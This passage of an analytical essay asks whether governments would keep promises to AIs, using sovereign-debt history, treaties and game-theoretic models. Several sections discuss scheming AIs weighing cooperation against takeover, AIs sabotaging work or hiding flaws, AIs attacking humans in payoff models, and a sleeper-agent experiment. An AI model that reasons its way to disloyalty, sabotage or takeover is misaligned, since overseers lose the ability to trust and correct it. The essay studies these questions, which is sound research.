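Governments may have broken these promises because the other side was weak, but other explanations fit some of the same facts, most obviously racism. In the blog post *The case for AI property rights*, guive blames Cherokee removal on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers off the land. Racism surely mattered. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned plantations, but many white Georgians would not accept them as neighbours on any terms. The shortage of police is less convincing because the government found several thousand soldiers to move the Cherokee in 1838, though driving out settlers year after year would have been harder and much less popular.

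Racism cannot explain the whole pattern, because officials treated people of the same race differently. The Philippine Scouts, who were part of the regular American army before the war, kept their full benefits in 1946, while the much larger Philippine army lost most of theirs. The Scouts' legal status was clearer, and paying them was cheap. But racism also helped make people weak by keeping them out of legislatures and juries, so it is hard to separate the effects of racism from those of weakness.

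Rising land values explain when the US government broke its promises to Native Americans better than racism does. The Cherokee and the Sioux both lost their land within about a decade of a gold discovery, just as governments have tended to nationalise oil companies when prices were high. But when a citizen's land became valuable, the government normally had to buy it or leave it alone. It could take land from the Cherokee and the Sioux partly because they were weaker.

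The Sioux obtained the 1868 treaty after fighting the army until it agreed to abandon its forts along a road through their hunting grounds. By 1877 the buffalo were disappearing and many Sioux needed government food. The United States made the promise when the Sioux were strong and broke it when they were weak, though prejudices on both sides had changed little. This is probably the best evidence for the power explanation, although the gold discovery between those dates may also have contributed. The United States also broke promises without a war, since the Cherokee had fought on Jackson's side in 1814 and were at peace with the United States when it removed them.

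guive also claims that removing the Cherokee was a costly mistake because other tribes then distrusted American offers, but gives no evidence. The government went on to sign many more treaties with Native nations. Tribes with few alternatives may have signed without trusting it, and in that case the damage to its reputation would not have restrained it much.

American veterans of the First World War fared better than the Filipinos. In 1924 Congress promised them a bonus, payable in 1945. When thousands marched on Washington in 1932 to ask for it early, the army drove them out of their camp. But there were more than three million veterans, and in 1936 Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto and paid about $2 billion, nine years ahead of schedule. The Filipinos waited 63 years for much less. The two groups differed in voting power, race, citizenship and the size of their claims, so the comparison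 cannot isolate any one cause.

Black veterans got the 1936 bonus too, although most Southern states kept them from voting. Congress had set the amount by length and place of service, so the Treasury owed them the same kind of payment as white veterans. But after the Second World War, local banks and officials often decided who received veterans' benefits. In Mississippi in 1947, Black borrowers got only two of the more than 3,000 home loans that the federal government guaranteed for veterans.

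Other weak promisees have enforced promises with a stronger party's help. In treaties of the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish in their usual places. By 1970 they were less than 1% of the state's population, and state officials were arresting them for fishing. The federal government sued the state on their behalf, and in 1974 a judge awarded them up to half of the harvestable salmon. White fishermen lost income and many defied the courts, but the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979. Keeping this promise cost the federal Treasury little, which may be why the federal government was willing to insist on it.

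The Black veterans' bonus suggests that an AI might be safer holding the same claim as people the government wants to pay. If its computing power came from a pool shared with hospitals and universities under one formula, officials could not cut the AI's share without cutting everyone's or openly rewriting the formula. A separate contract with the AI would be much easier to cancel. The tribes' fishing rights suggest that one part of government could also protect an AI by suing another on its behalf, as long as the loss falls on someone other than the part that sues. This might not work in the computing example, because the government that would have to sue also wants the machines.

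## The argument that trade and shared property rules would protect AIs

The tribes that kept their fishing rights needed the federal government to sue for them. Salib and Goldstein think that AIs could manage without such a protector, because a government that profits from trading with them would lose more than it gained by turning on them. They argue this using what they believe is the first formal model of competition between humans and AIs of human-level ability.

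### 1,667 trades

The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means doing anything that stops an AI from pursuing its own goals, such as switching it off, retraining it or controlling it completely. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they destroy much of what they are fighting over and get 1,000 each. Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs leave them alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs attack. The same is true for the AIs, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

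Contracts add a game with much smaller stakes. Suppose an AI sells a vaccine for computing power. If both sides perform, each gets 3, and if neither does, each keeps what it had, worth 1. Without a court, a buyer who took the vaccine and refused to pay would get 5 and leave the seller with nothing, so nobody would trade. If a court makes the buyer pay the price plus the cost of the lawsuit, cheating yields only 2, and both sides perform.

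The two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have taken by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides' commitments to trade are credible.

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that humans would keep every promise to AIs. If humans gave AIs a right not to be switched off or retrained, an AI that submitted to human control would get 1,500 in the model instead of nothing, and humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Because humans lose as much as the AIs gain, Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to doubt that humans would honour the right when it became burdensome. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would also have a reason to attack early. Contracts should avoid this problem because both sides gain from them.

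But the two sides may not gain at the same time. In the computing example, the hospitals have had the treatment since the first day, and the government gives up 100 units with each remaining delivery and gets nothing in return. By the sixth year, the promise has become a transfer from humans to an AI, like a right not to be switched off. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, the AI should doubt that the government will keep it. Only the prospect of further trades could make the government keep its promise, so a lot depends on how much it values them.

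### When future trades count for less

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, including in the worked example in their appendix. They write in a footnote that adding it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to win.

More rounds do not always help, however. If the government values a trade in the next round at d times a trade today, where d is its discount factor, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth

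3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

At d = 0.99 the whole series is worth 300, and no number of trades will bring it to 5,000. Trade beats attack only if d is above 0.9994. How demanding that is depends on how often the two sides trade:

| Trades a year | Highest yearly discount rate at which trade beats attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 12 | 0.7% |
| 52 | 3.2% |
| 365 | 24% |

A government that discounted the future at 4% would keep the peace with AIs if it traded with them every day, but would attack them if it traded with them once a week.

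Trade protects an AI only if a year of trade is worth more to the government than its discount rate times whatever it could seize. This is the condition Eaton and Gersovitz found for repaying a loan, applied to AIs. Salib and Goldstein could fairly reply that their numbers are only illustrations and that they expect billions of contracts, but the condition applies whatever the numbers are. Some AIs might meet it easily, but the model gives no reason to think that most would.

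For trade to protect AIs, its gains also have to reach the people who decide whether to seize an AI's machines. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as a single player, but ministers would make that decision, while patients and drug companies would collect much of the benefit of the AI's discoveries. A minister who cared only about the next four years would need trade to be worth 1,250 a year to match a gain of 5,000 from seizure.

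The model may also understate the profit from attacking, because it sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 whatever it has earned before. A government that attacked after 1,000 trades would therefore give up the 3,000 it had already gained. But a government that seizes an AI's machines keeps the medicines it has already bought. If it keeps its earlier gains, completed trades do nothing to protect the AI, and on any date attacking is unprofitable only if another 1,667 trades still lie ahead.

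In the appendix example, peace depends on attackers losing their earnings from trade. The game lasts three rounds. A kept contract pays each side 4, attacking an unprepared opponent pays 10, and if both sides attack, each gets 2. Trading in all three rounds earns 12, so neither side attacks. If attackers kept their earnings, a side that traded twice and then attacked would get 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would therefore attack in the third round. Expecting that, they would attack in the second, and, by the same reasoning, in the first.

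Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation in their main model requires trade to have no known end, and they argue that it may have none. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI that was better than humans at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its machines so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable. Humans and AIs may therefore keep trading for a very long time, but newer systems will replace each AI, so a government could trade with AIs for a century and cheat each one as its successor arrived.

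An AI that prospered would also become a more tempting target. Suppose trade brings the government and an AI 10 each per year, and the AI saves its whole share. At a discount rate of 5%, all future trade is worth 200 to the government. After twenty years the AI has saved 200, and after that the government gains more by taking the savings than by continuing to trade. In the model, the prize stays at 5,000 however rich the AIs become. An AI could protect itself by using its computing power as it arrived and saving little, but then it would have less for a court to fine, and Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property partly so that courts can fine them.

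### How sure each side has to be

Salib and Goldstein concede that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is worth more than attacking. If humans expect the AIs to attack, they do better by attacking too, since that gives them a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing.

Their payoffs show how much trust each side needs. If the two sides expect 1,667 trades, worth 5,001 in total, trade just beats attacking, and a government should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the AIs will too. With 2,000 trades, worth 6,000, it needs to be only 50% sure, and if trade is worth 10,000, about 17% sure. So 1,667 trades are not enough for two sides that distrust each other.

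Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could win this trust by giving AIs rights early, while the AIs are still too weak to attack. Humans could dominate such AIs and keep the gains for themselves, so sharing the gains would be a convincing sign of good faith.

They also reassure readers who worry that such rights would be hard to withdraw. They expect that if some AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would unite around the view that sharing the world with AIs was unsafe, and they doubt that the AIs' rights would prevent a response. An AI could reasonably take this as a warning that it might keep every contract it signed and still lose everything it owned because a different AI had attacked someone. Granting rights early would show what humans intended at the time, but it would be weak evidence of what they would do once frightened.

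### Taxing an AI instead of attacking it

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. But a government can take most of what an AI earns without violence.

In the model, an AI gets 3 from a trade and 1 if it doesn't trade. If the government taxed away 1.9, the AI would keep 1.1 and would still do better by trading. The human side would get 4.9 instead of 3, almost as much as it would get by taking the goods without paying. The government could collect the tax again in the next round.

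In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi gives an example of this pattern. After conquering China, the Mongols planned to kill its people and turn the farmland into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep farming and tax them instead. The Mongols chose trade over destruction, as the model predicts, but they also set the terms.

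Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a future government might tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless, which would be an argument for letting AIs vote. They answer that foreign companies and immigrants have stable contract and property rights without full political rights, and that few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. They give no figures on tax rates and reach no firm view on whether AIs need the vote.

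The argument is broadly right about future work. Suppose an AI would do 100 units of work untaxed, 50 under a 50% tax and 10 under a 90% tax. The 50% tax would raise 25 units and the 90% tax only 9, so a government that looked ahead would stop at about half. It would have no such reason to spare savings or payment for work already done. Britain, for example, raised its North Sea oil tax when many of the companies' platforms were already in place.

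Foreign companies and immigrants also have protections that an AI might lack. A company can build its next factory elsewhere, and its home government may complain on its behalf. Immigrants usually pay income tax at the same rates as citizens, so a government that wanted to take 75% of their wages would have to take 75% of its voters' wages too. Voters would not directly pay a tax that applied only to AIs.

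The Jews of medieval England had enforceable contracts but none of these protections. Kings treated them and everything they owned as royal property. Royal courts enforced the loans they made, and the king could tax them whenever he liked without anyone's consent. In the 1240s and 1250s Henry III taxed them so heavily that he ruined many of them. Edward I expelled them all in 1290, when they had little left to tax, and Parliament granted him an exceptionally large tax that year. Religious hatred had a great deal to do with this treatment, but kings had enforced the lenders' contracts for about a century beforehand because the contracts produced income that the kings could take.

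Unlike those lenders, an AI might be able to retaliate. If taxes left it with 1.1 from each trade, it would need 4,546 trades instead of 1,667 before peace was better for it than an attack. A government that feared its AIs would therefore have reason to tax them lightly. This would protect only AIs strong enough to be dangerous, and the government might prefer to weaken them.

### Fear of being next

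None of this gives a government a reason to keep a promise to an AI that it no longer needs. Assadi's argument might give one, because it does not depend on the victim still having something to sell.

He asks why the other 49 American states do not take everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to permit it, and they would win any war over it. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly out of fear. Everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing. Divided equally, Alaska would bring each American about $3,000. American households own well over $150 trillion, so if the seizure reduced the value of that wealth by even 1%, they would lose more than they gained.

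His historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. On AXRP he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) by almost 60%. The policy cannot account for all of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and had lost much of its industry and farmland in the First World War. The example also doesn't test whether fear spreads from one group to another. The Bolsheviks took grain from peasants across the country, so those who planted less could have been reacting to the loss of their own harvests.

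Assadi uses the argument to explain why AIs would spare humans even after human work became worthless to them. If strong AIs robbed humans, weaker AIs would fear for their own property. By the same reasoning, a government might keep its promises to AIs if people and companies would see a broken promise to an AI as a threat to themselves.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that the fear depends on the onlooker being somewhat like the victim. He would worry if the other states robbed Alaska, because he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. AIs that did all the useful work would be in a different position from humans who did none, so they could conclude that only those who do no useful work lose their property.

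Assadi replies that newer AIs will eventually make the older ones useless too, and that the older ones will still have savings to protect. A rule that those who don't work lose their property is bad for anyone who plans to retire. The strongest AIs might never expect to become useless, but if they robbed humans, weaker AIs might stop working for the same wages.

This reply works well when AIs are the ones seizing property, but much less well when a human government is. A bondholder will probably grow old and stop working, which gives him a reason to protect retirees' property, but he will never become an AI. Tennessee and other states already distinguish humans from AIs in law, so human owners could see where the seizures would stop.

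Assadi also admits that his argument fails if the strong can switch to some other workable rule, such as property for AIs only. For a government, the obvious alternative is property for humans and their companies only, which has been the rule in every country until now. A legislature that cancelled AIs' property rights soon after granting them could describe this as a return to normal, and investors would probably agree. The switch would be more disruptive if AIs had owned property for decades and had become lenders, landlords and customers to millions of people.

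Assadi argues that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others, and adapts Martin Niemöller's words about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His story also supports Filan, because he did not act until the victims were people he saw as part of his own group.

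The point about retirement still applies among AIs. A newer AI that watched the government cheat an older one could demand payment before it started work. At a discount rate of 5%, 100 units of computing power a year for twenty years is worth about 1,246 units today, and a government might not have that many available at once. It could no longer get a treatment now and pay for it over twenty years. That loss is substantial only if the government wants more such treatments and cannot get them for less.

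Assadi also compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far more sophisticated, and it does not take his ice cream. But the police would stop Amazon if it tried, whether or not the man's loss frightened other traders, and no police force has the same power over a government.

He also accepts that taking a great deal from a weaker group can be rational, though he thinks taking everything rarely is. On the podcast he describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to press Native nations into giving up most of their land in exchange for ploughs and training in modern farming. He calls the plan economically rational but does not call it just. A government that took back half of an AI's machines and kept supplying the rest would be doing something similar.

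### Whom earlier seizures frightened

Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on a case in which a targeted seizure did frighten outsiders. The Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants from families of converted Jews and kept their assets. Foreigners then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not collect a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prison, though they did not expect to be arrested themselves.

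An AI might get similar protection by borrowing. If a bank had lent it money against its machines, the bank would lose when the government took them, and other banks would hesitate to lend to other AIs. The government could avoid this by repaying the bank and keeping the rest. The Inquisition carried on despite the damage its seizures caused, because it kept what it took while merchants bore the losses, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it. Likewise, a defence ministry that took an AI's machines would keep them, while the health ministry would find that no AI would work on the next treatment without payment in advance.

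English kings also found new lenders after ruining old ones. Edward I was already borrowing from the Riccardi, bankers from Lucca, when he expelled the Jews. In 1294 he seized the Riccardi's assets in England. The Frescobaldi of Florence replaced them within a few years and lent to the Crown until Edward II's opponents drove them out in 1311. The Bardi and Peruzzi, also from Florence, lent to Edward III, who stopped repaying them in the 1340s. The later bankers must have known what happened to the earlier ones, but they lent anyway and asked for better security. The Frescobaldi, for example, took control of the customs revenue. The economic historian John Veitch argued that medieval rulers tended to seize a group's wealth when they had another source of money.

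The prospect of frightening other property owners did not stop Idi Amin from expropriating Uganda's Asian population, and some of those owners were right to be afraid. In August 1972 he gave the Asian population ninety days to leave, and he handed many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters. That December he began seizing British-owned companies and tea estates as well. Uganda's economy shrank badly, but nobody can say how much of the decline came from fear among the owners who remained, because the people he expelled had run much of the country's trade and industry and their departure alone would have done great damage.

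Lenders in the 1970s seem to have worried little about the expropriation of oil and mining companies. Expropriations peaked in that decade, while private lending to poorer countries was growing fast. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trends cover many countries and the governments that borrowed most were not always the ones that seized most. But it fits Tomz and Wright's finding that defaults and expropriations rarely happened together.

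One government's seizure may also encourage others. Filan worries that once one AI had robbed humans and got away with it, other AIs would have less reason to hold back. Something like this may have happened in the 1970s, when governments could see their neighbours taking over foreign companies. But high commodity prices tempted all of them at the same time, which may explain the wave of seizures without imitation.

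The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 is a better test of whether such actions frighten onlookers, because the onlookers were other central banks, which can move their money. According to the World Gold Council, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade. Foreign governments can't freeze gold that a country keeps in its own vault. China, which has reason to expect similar treatment, was among the largest buyers. But so was Poland, a close ally of the governments that froze the reserves, and the euro's share of the world's reserves stayed at around 20%. Some of the buying was probably a response to the freeze, mainly by countries that could imagine being treated like Russia, but few of a government's human creditors would imagine being treated like an AI.

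## How far an AI resembles a bondholder

An investor who held Argentine bonds in 2001 could read about the default in a newspaper, hire a lawyer, or sell the bonds to a fund better able to sue. An AI waiting for a government to deliver computing power could do none of these things on its own. Some other differences would help the AI, and the biggest may be that a government made rich by AI could keep its promises very cheaply.

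### Paying out of a much larger economy

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests that humans promise large rewards to AIs that help them stay in control. Humans would pay most of the reward only after they had learned to build safe AIs and become far richer. By then, a reward that looks enormous today would be a tiny share of human wealth.

Suppose the 100 units a year in the computing example are 1% of the government's computing power when it signs the contract. If the government doubles its computing power every year, those units will be about 0.03% of the total after five years. A fixed money debt also shrinks relative to a growing economy, but at 3% growth it takes about 23 years to halve as a share of the economy.

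The proposal adds that many of the people who made the promise would still be alive, and that most people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. It concedes in a note that such a large upheaval might leave people unwilling to pay, or bring to power a faction that had made no promise.

This argument has some historical support, since Congress paid the Filipino veterans once the bill had shrunk. But the United States was many times richer in 1980 than in 1877, and it still awarded the Sioux only simple interest. A richer country may also need its lenders less, as Eaton and Gersovitz warned. A government that grew rich through AI would probably still need AIs, but it might not need the particular AI it owed.

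In the computing example, deliveries start at once, while machines are still scarce. Postponing them until machines are cheap would reduce the temptation to cheat but give later governments decades in which to disown the promise. An AI whose whole reward was thirty years away would also get no early warning of a default, whereas a bondholder learns every few months whether the government is still paying.

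### Early AIs and their successors

A mine owner loses bargaining power once the mine is open. An individual AI is likely to lose power over time too, although AIs as a group may gain it as they improve. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider an AI that secretly has goals of its own but is too weak to seize power. It should expect more capable systems to replace it. Those systems might not share its goals, and it cannot negotiate with them because they do not exist yet.

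Such an AI has poor alternatives, so it might accept a promise that no lender would. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs* compares the AI's two options. Cooperating is worth the value of the reward times the chance that humans stay in control. Working against humans is worth how much more the AI would gain from a takeover than from the reward, times the chance that its own disloyalty would cause the takeover.

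Suppose the reward is worth 100 to the AI, a takeover is worth 1,000, and humans have a 90% chance of staying in control. If the AI's disloyalty would raise the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, it should cooperate as long as it thinks humans are at least 11% likely to keep their promise. If its disloyalty would raise the chance by 30 points, a reward of 100 is too small even if the AI is certain of getting it.

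Governments could strike deals with early AIs despite having little credibility. A lender who saw an 11% chance of repayment would invest elsewhere, but an early AI has no alternative. For the same reason, it could do little if the government cheated it.

Later, stronger AIs might punish a government for breaking its promise to an earlier one. They might do this even if they didn't share the earlier AI's goals, because they could conclude that the government might cheat them too. But *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs* and Stastny and colleagues also suggest training successive generations to have different goals, so that an early AI has less reason to help a later one take over. That is sensible for safety, but it would also remove the successors most likely to care about an old debt.

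### What an AI can find out

Lenders can refuse credit to a defaulter only if they know about the default. Lukas Finnveden points out in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is a test. Developers also choose a model's training text and could leave out reports of a broken promise.

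A government could break a promise to one AI and lose nothing if no later AI heard about it. But a government that kept its promises would also have trouble proving it, and an AI that believed nothing it was told would treat honest and dishonest governments alike. The second problem may be more serious because it removes the reward for honesty.

A government would find it hard to hide a public breach from AI systems. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people would widely discuss the cancellation of a famous twenty-year contract. To hide the breach, the government would have to persuade every developer, including foreign ones with no reason to oblige, to remove those discussions from its training data. A secret contract would be much easier to break quietly.

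Finnveden proposes that AI companies never lie to AIs about deals, choose a fixed string of text and always tell the truth where it appears, and compensate AIs harmed by deception. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated staff could put a statement between special "honesty tags". Software would strip the tags from users' messages, and a compliance officer would review every use each quarter. The company would keep the files of the models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later. If a model had to withstand any input and the company had trained it not to rely on the tags, testers could still lie to it between them.

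The tags would help an AI distinguish a real offer from a test, but not predict what the next government will do. An official could truthfully write between the tags that the government intends to deliver computing power for twenty years, and a new administration could stop deliveries in the sixth year.

An AI with more freedom could check claims for itself. In a discussion of deals with AIs, Cleo Nardo observed that a company could easily fake an email from someone the AI trusted but would find a video call harder to fake. An AI that moved freely around the internet would be even harder to fool, but also harder for humans to monitor. A government worried about the AI's goals might prefer to keep it confined, even if that made the government's promises less believable.

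### Judging the AI's side of the bargain

A bondholder has done its part once it hands over the money, and nobody disputes how much it lent. Whether an AI has done its part may be far less clear. Stastny and colleagues expect that humans often won't be able to tell whether an AI sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas until years later, when they have better tools. They would make some payments depend on what humans find then.

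This protects humans from paying an AI that cheated, but it may let the debtor decide whether it owes anything. A government that was short of machines could claim that the AI had sabotaged a project in its third year. Suppliers face similar disputes over the quality of their goods, and governments in financial trouble fall further behind with suppliers than with any other foreign creditors. The AI's claim is safer in the computing example, because hospitals would soon know whether the treatment worked.

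Voters may also dislike the payment itself. Paying an AI for admitting that it schemed against humans could look like rewarding blackmail, and Transformer raises the worry that an AI might scheme in order to sell the evidence. A candidate who opposed paying would therefore have a respectable argument as well as a popular one. Argentina's "vulture" creditors were also resented, but they could sue in New York, and an AI may have no similar recourse.

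Stastny and colleagues think people would be more likely to keep promises to AIs if concern for AI welfare became more widespread. This seems right, but the AI's income would then depend on public sympathy lasting for twenty years.

The strongest reason to expect governments to keep promises to AIs is that they may want later AIs to trust them. A lender's money is worth the same whatever the lender thinks of the government, but an AI that distrusts a government can leave something out when it reports on its own goals or on a weakness in a computer network, and nobody may notice. A government that expected to need many such reports would therefore have a good reason to protect its reputation among AIs. It might still try to earn trust by keeping many small promises and then break a large one.

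### Putting a person between the state and the AI

Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation whose trustees would represent AIs that had made deals with humans. An AI company would donate money to it and reserve the money for a particular AI's interests. The trustees would mostly invest the money until the world was stable enough to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Then they and the AI would decide how to spend it, on anything legal that did not endanger people. The AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company.

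*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo 2025) describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. An AI company makes a contract with a person its AI trusts. The person promises to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and the company promises to pay the person if the AI works safely and would spend the money acceptably. Because both sides have obligations, the agreement should count as an ordinary contract. The person separately promises the AI to spend the money as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise.

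If the company refuses to pay, the person can sue and spend the proceeds as the AI wishes. Nardo thinks an AI might trust this arrangement more than a legal right of its own, because human courts might not side with an AI against humans when it mattered.

Both schemes concern AI companies. Applying them to a government is an extrapolation, and the result differs because a government can change the law that protects the trustee.

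| Threat | Foundation paid in advance | Contract with a trusted person |
|---|---|---|
| The government stops paying | No effect on money already handed over | The person can sue, if the state allows it |
| A court rules that an AI cannot be a party to a contract | Avoided | Avoided |
| The human keeps the money | A court may be able to step in | No legal remedy |
| The government imposes a special tax | Exposed | Exposed |
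| A new statute cancels the arrangement | Exposed | Exposed, but the person may win damages |

Paying the foundation in advance removes the risk of default but replaces it with a risk of expropriation. Twenty years of promised deliveries would become one large fund in a known place, which a legislature could tax at 95%.

American law allows for such a fund. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some version, lets a trust serve a purpose instead of a person, normally for up to 21 years, and a court can appoint someone to enforce it. Courts also enforce trusts for pets, though they may decide how much a pet needs. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog when she died in 2007, and a judge cut it to $2 million the following year, a reduction of 83%. The dog had no use for the rest of the money. An AI might have a use for all the money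 in its fund but fail to persuade a judge of that.

Under Weil's scheme, the money would belong to a person, and the government could not easily write a tax that applied only to that person. But the person would have recommended the deal in public, so officials would know who had the money. Even without a special tax, the payment might count as the person's income, which the federal government taxes at up to 37%.

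If a statute cancelled the contract, the plaintiff would now be a human. The thrifts' victory in *Winstar* suggests that this person could claim damages from the United States, and the government could not object that an AI is not a "person". As with a direct contract, the government should promise money, because a person with no use for the machines might be unable to show a loss.

Nardo suggests that the AI choose several people, preferably in different countries. If ten people each had a 90% chance of keeping their word and decided independently, the chance that all ten would cheat the AI would be 1 in 10 billion, compared with 1 in 10 for a single person. Choosing several people doesn't protect the AI against a law that voids all ten contracts at once. Choosing people in other countries makes the AI safer mainly if a foreign court can reach something the government owns.

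Readers of Nardo's proposal also pointed out that a company could quietly settle with the trusted person or drive them into bankruptcy. One reader suggested that an independent agent hold the money from the start, so that the trusted person would only judge whether the AI had earned it. Another thought AIs might take over before any court reached a verdict. Nardo later came to think most of the credibility would come from the character of the people involved, and little from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

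### What people have promised AIs so far

The clearest promise that anyone has kept to an AI is still Greenblatt and Fish's donation on behalf of Claude 3 Opus, though the experiment was otherwise partly fictional. Finnveden notes that the prompt made false statements about how Anthropic trained its models, and he recommends that similar experiments tell the model which commitments are real. Fish explained the true situation to the model afterwards. Greenblatt also acknowledged that the prompt might have led the model to think Fish would read every objection, when he had time for only some of them.

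Other researchers made an offer and did not follow through. Finnveden cites an experiment in the "sleeper agents" paper, which trained models to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared. The researchers did nothing for the model even when it confessed. He advises against repeating this because it resembles the situations in which people will most want AIs to believe them.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping that promise costs little, and no model could sue if the company broke it. All of these promises came from companies or researchers. No government appears to have promised an AI anything, although one government has reopened terms with a company that makes AIs.

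The US Defense Department (now called the Department of War by the government) had used Anthropic's Claude models under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy had contained both limits "at all times". In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new use of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

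On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a security risk to the military's supply chain or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had exceeded the law on supply-chain risks.

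In this dispute, a government treated limits it had worked under as open to revision and threatened penalties far larger than the loss of the business. It was not a default, because everyone agreed that the department could choose another supplier, and the department demanded the change while negotiating a new contract. Anthropic won because it could sue, which an AI in its place could not have done. The order also records that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

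The government did not want to lose Anthropic as a supplier altogether. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, an under secretary wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. This fits the theory that a government is more careful with a partner it cannot easily replace, although the government had already tried to punish Anthropic before that email.

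### The twenty-year promise again

If a year's delivery of 100 units of computing power is worth 1, twenty yearly deliveries are worth about 12.5 today at a discount rate of 5%. The government saves that amount if it cancels the deliveries as soon as it has the treatment. Suppose it also hopes to make future deals worth 60 with other AIs. If there is an even chance that those AIs would hear of the breach and refuse to deal, the expected loss is 30. This is more than the 12.5 saved, so the government keeps its promise.

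If the government can replace nine-tenths of those deals, for example by dealing with AIs that ask for payment in advance, its expected loss falls to 3 and it breaks the promise.

If the government cannot replace any of the deals, it does better by keeping its word when the chance of discovery and refusal is above about 21%. If that chance is 50%, it does better by cheating once it can replace more than about 58% of the deals. Ordinary secrecy alone might therefore not make cheating worthwhile, but a competitive market in AI services could.

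Impatience matters less than it might seem, because it lowers the value of both the future deals and the deliveries. Suppose the 60 consists of deals worth 3 a year forever. At a discount rate of 20%, the deals are worth 15 and the deliveries 4.9. Half of 15 is still more than 4.9, so even an impatient government keeps its promise. If the deals did not begin for another five years, their value would fall to 6. Half of that is less than 4.9, so the impatient government would cheat, while a patient one would still keep its promise.

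Cheaper computing could give a government reason to keep its promise even when reputation is a weak incentive. If the cost of each year's delivery falls by 25% a year, all twenty deliveries cost the government 2.5, so an expected loss of 3 from breaking the promise is enough to make keeping it worthwhile. A war or a shortage would weaken that reason by making deliveries more expensive.

A human who could sue would help less. At the original cost, with nine-tenths of the deals replaceable, the government would keep its promise only if it expected that courts would otherwise make it pay at least 76% of the debt. Few creditors of foreign states could have counted on that, and the government would discount a judgment that took as long as the thrifts' did.

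### How much the comparison can bear

All these numbers are invented, and real ones cannot be estimated from the history of sovereign debt. Defaults came in waves, so the 327 restructurings amount to far fewer independent events. There is even less evidence on promises to weak groups, with only a handful of cases, which differ in race, law and the value of what the government wanted.

Some of those cases are well known because the victims had a written treaty and eventually reached a court. Spoken promises that officials forgot left little trace, and so did the many pensions that governments paid on time to people with no influence. Nobody can therefore tell from the surviving records how often governments cheat the weak, or whether those records make cheating look more or less common than it is.

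Lenders also chose their borrowers, so the high returns recorded on government bonds come only from states that investors were willing to finance. An AI confined to one country's data centres could not choose whose promise to accept, and could therefore fare worse than bondholders did.

Governments have made promises to non-human parties before, but humans had a stake in whether those promises were kept. Companies have shareholders. Indian law lets a Hindu deity own property and sue through a human representative, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the deity Ram Lalla in the dispute over land at Ayodhya, a case millions of voters cared about. No government has had to decide whether to pay a non-human party that had bargained for itself, when no human would lose anything if it went unpaid.

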